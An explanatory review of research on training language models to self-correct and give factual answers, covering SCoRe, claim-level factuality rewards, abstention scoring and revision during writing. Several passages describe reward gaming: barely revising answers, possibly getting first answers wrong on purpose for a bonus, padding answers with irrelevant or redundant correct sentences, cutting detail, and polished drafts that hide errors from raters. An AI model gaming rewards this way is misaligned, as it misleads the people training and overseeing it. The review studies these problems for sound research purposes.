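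One way to teach a model to correct itself is to train it on examples of correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics problems in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained the model to imitate cases in which it had corrected a wrong solution. They also tried pairing wrong solutions with separately written right ones, and then developed their own method, SCoRe. The repair and harm rates below are calculated from their published figures.

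| Training | Accuracy, first → second answer | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% → 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% → 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful corrections and answers that stayed right | 53.6% → 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pairs of wrong and right solutions | 52.4% → 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% → 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

A model trained only on successful corrections sees no examples of a right answer being left alone. Adding examples of answers that stayed right made the model spoil right answers less often, but it also fixed wrong answers half as often. When the researchers added such examples to the paired solutions, the model's revisions stopped changing whether an answer was right. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". A model can do well in training by giving its best answer first and then barely changing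 it.

Another weakness of imitation was that the wrong answers in the training examples came from the model as it was before training. As training on the paired solutions continued, the model got better at correcting those old mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones it was making.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, so the model practises on its current mistakes. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. This keeps it from simply improving the first answer and repeating it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

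> bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With α = 2, for example, correcting a wrong answer adds a bonus of 2, and spoiling a right one subtracts 2. A wrong answer followed by a right one then scores 3 points in total, while two right answers score 2. This could in principle encourage a model to get the first answer wrong on purpose. The mathematics results show no sign of this, since first answers improved too.

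Before SCoRe training, a second attempt at the mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. Correction improved more on programming tasks, where Gemini 1.0 Pro's correction rate rose from about 17% to 32%. After training, its second attempt raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

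SCoRe needs a way to check answers during training, though not afterwards. A program compared each mathematics answer with an answer key and ran tests on code, but a biography has no answer key or tests to check it against.

### Rewarding claims that hold up

Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Math and Code* that factual questions lack easy checks like these, and that an answer can earn a good overall reward while containing false sentences. Their method uses a large body of text to score individual sentences during training. It improved the accuracy of all six models they tried on all five standard tests of factual questions.

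Longer answers can earn a high score in less useful ways. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write long factual answers from memory. During training, another model split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. If F of T claims had support, the full reward was

> F ÷ (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

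The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. Setting λ or μ to zero removes the term it multiplies. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. A separate judge, GPT-4o, made the comparisons in the last column.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Judge prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
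| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The model with the highest factuality scores gave the answers that the judge rated lowest. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then filled the rest of its answer with correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance fixed most of this problem but slightly reduced precision.

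These gains are large for a model that couldn't search. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% and the number of supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8, so the model wasn't just leaving out doubtful claims. It may have learned to recall more of what its weights already contained. However, nobody checked the claims by hand, and the final scores came from another version of the checking method used in training, so part of the gain could come from claims that this method tends to accept, whether or not they are true.

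### When the safest answer is a short one

A stricter reward can make answers much less detailed. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an answer 1 point if every factual sentence was supported and 0 otherwise. The easiest way to score better under this rule is to write fewer factual sentences. If each one independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 16 earns the point 44% of the time and an answer with eight earns it 66% of the time.

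With this reward, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers without an unsupported sentence rose from 21% to 41%. But its score for covering the points that a good answer should include fell from 0.46 to 0.33, and the average number of claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7. Rewarding only coverage had the opposite effect, raising the average to 36.0 claims and lowering the share of answers without an unsupported sentence to 10%. A mixed reward, which also counted relevance, raised that share from 21% to 27% and the coverage score from 0.46 to 0.50.

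These averages include answers based on supplied documents. When the models wrote biographies from memory, few of the biographies had support for every sentence under any reward, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' limited knowledge. The main exception was a DeepSeek model trained with a reward for support, detail and relevance. One judge found 16% of its biographies fully supported and another found 41%, but by the judges' counts the biographies contained only about three to five claims each.

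Models can also pad an answer with safe sentences. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded models for each sentence of their reasoning that was faithful to a supplied text, and reports that they started adding correct sentences that contributed nothing. It therefore treats a sentence as redundant if it closely resembles an earlier one.

Another option is to reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two ways of scoring short answers. When false answers and "I don't know" both scored −1, training did not favor the admission over a false answer, and models almost stopped making it. When "I don't know" scored 0 instead, they kept making it. With 1 point for a right answer, a guess then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. This matches the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for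 tests, with a confidence target of 50%.

The size of the reward for abstaining matters too. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models.

### Does correction learned on mathematics carry over to facts?

Kumar and colleagues tested SCoRe only on mathematics and code, so their results don't show whether it reduces factual errors. Reasoning models offer indirect evidence, because developers train many of them largely on problems with checkable answers. Chen and colleagues compared two of these models with similar ones that don't reason before answering. On long factual answers, DeepSeek-R1's precision was 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B's was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. The models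 in each pair differ in other ways, so reasoning training may not be the only cause, but it didn't guarantee more precise answers.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored. On biographies without search, gpt-5-thinking got only 3.7% of its claims wrong. But its training may have included rewards for factual accuracy, so this result doesn't show that practice on mathematics was enough to produce the low error rate.

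Training can also target factual correction directly. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a language model with web search labeled statements by Gemma 3 12B as supported or invented. Probes of Gemma's internal activity learned to predict those labels, and their predictions served as the reward for training Gemma. The trained model invented less, and it could correct its mistakes when a monitoring system showed it where to look and prompted it to fix them.

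### Learning to revise while writing

*R2-Write* found that models' habit of checking their work doesn't carry over well from mathematics to writing. A Qwen3 model that reasons before answering scored 73.9% on a mathematics competition, compared with 24.6% for a version that doesn't, but on a writing test the two scored 79.1 and 78.2. The models' reasoning on mathematics often included checking answers and going back to fix mistakes, while their reasoning on writing was mostly planning.

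A judge model scores each draft and its rewrite, and the method keeps the rewrite as a training example only if it scores higher. After the writing model trains on these examples, reinforcement learning rewards it when it identifies a real problem, proposes a suitable change and makes that change in the final text. Qwen3-8B's score on the writing test rose from 71.8 to 83.8.

Most of the useful revisions improved the writing rather than the facts. Another model classified 70% of those on the writing test as general improvements in quality and 20% as factual or logical corrections. For research reports, the figures were 41% and 35%. The corrections in the reports resolved contradictions with material the writer had received. The reports' score for contradicting key points in reference material also fell slightly, from 2.62 to 2.10. But the main tests don't check whether individual claims are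 true, so the writer could still have been inventing books that the supplied material never mentioned.

### Supervising a model through polished drafts

People who rate only polished answers face the same problem as the judge in the biography example. A rater who read unselected drafts would find a visible mistake in 40% of them and learn to distrust the model. If the rater read only the best of 32, almost none would have a visible mistake, but two thirds would contain a hidden error. Approving these biographies would also reward their hidden errors.

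Supervisors therefore need to see some of the original drafts and check claims in the final versions against sources. Checking every claim takes a lot of work, but a random sample can reveal a high error rate. If 10% of claims are false, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one false claim. If only 3.7% are false, the chance falls to about 53%, so supervisors have to check more claims as models improve.
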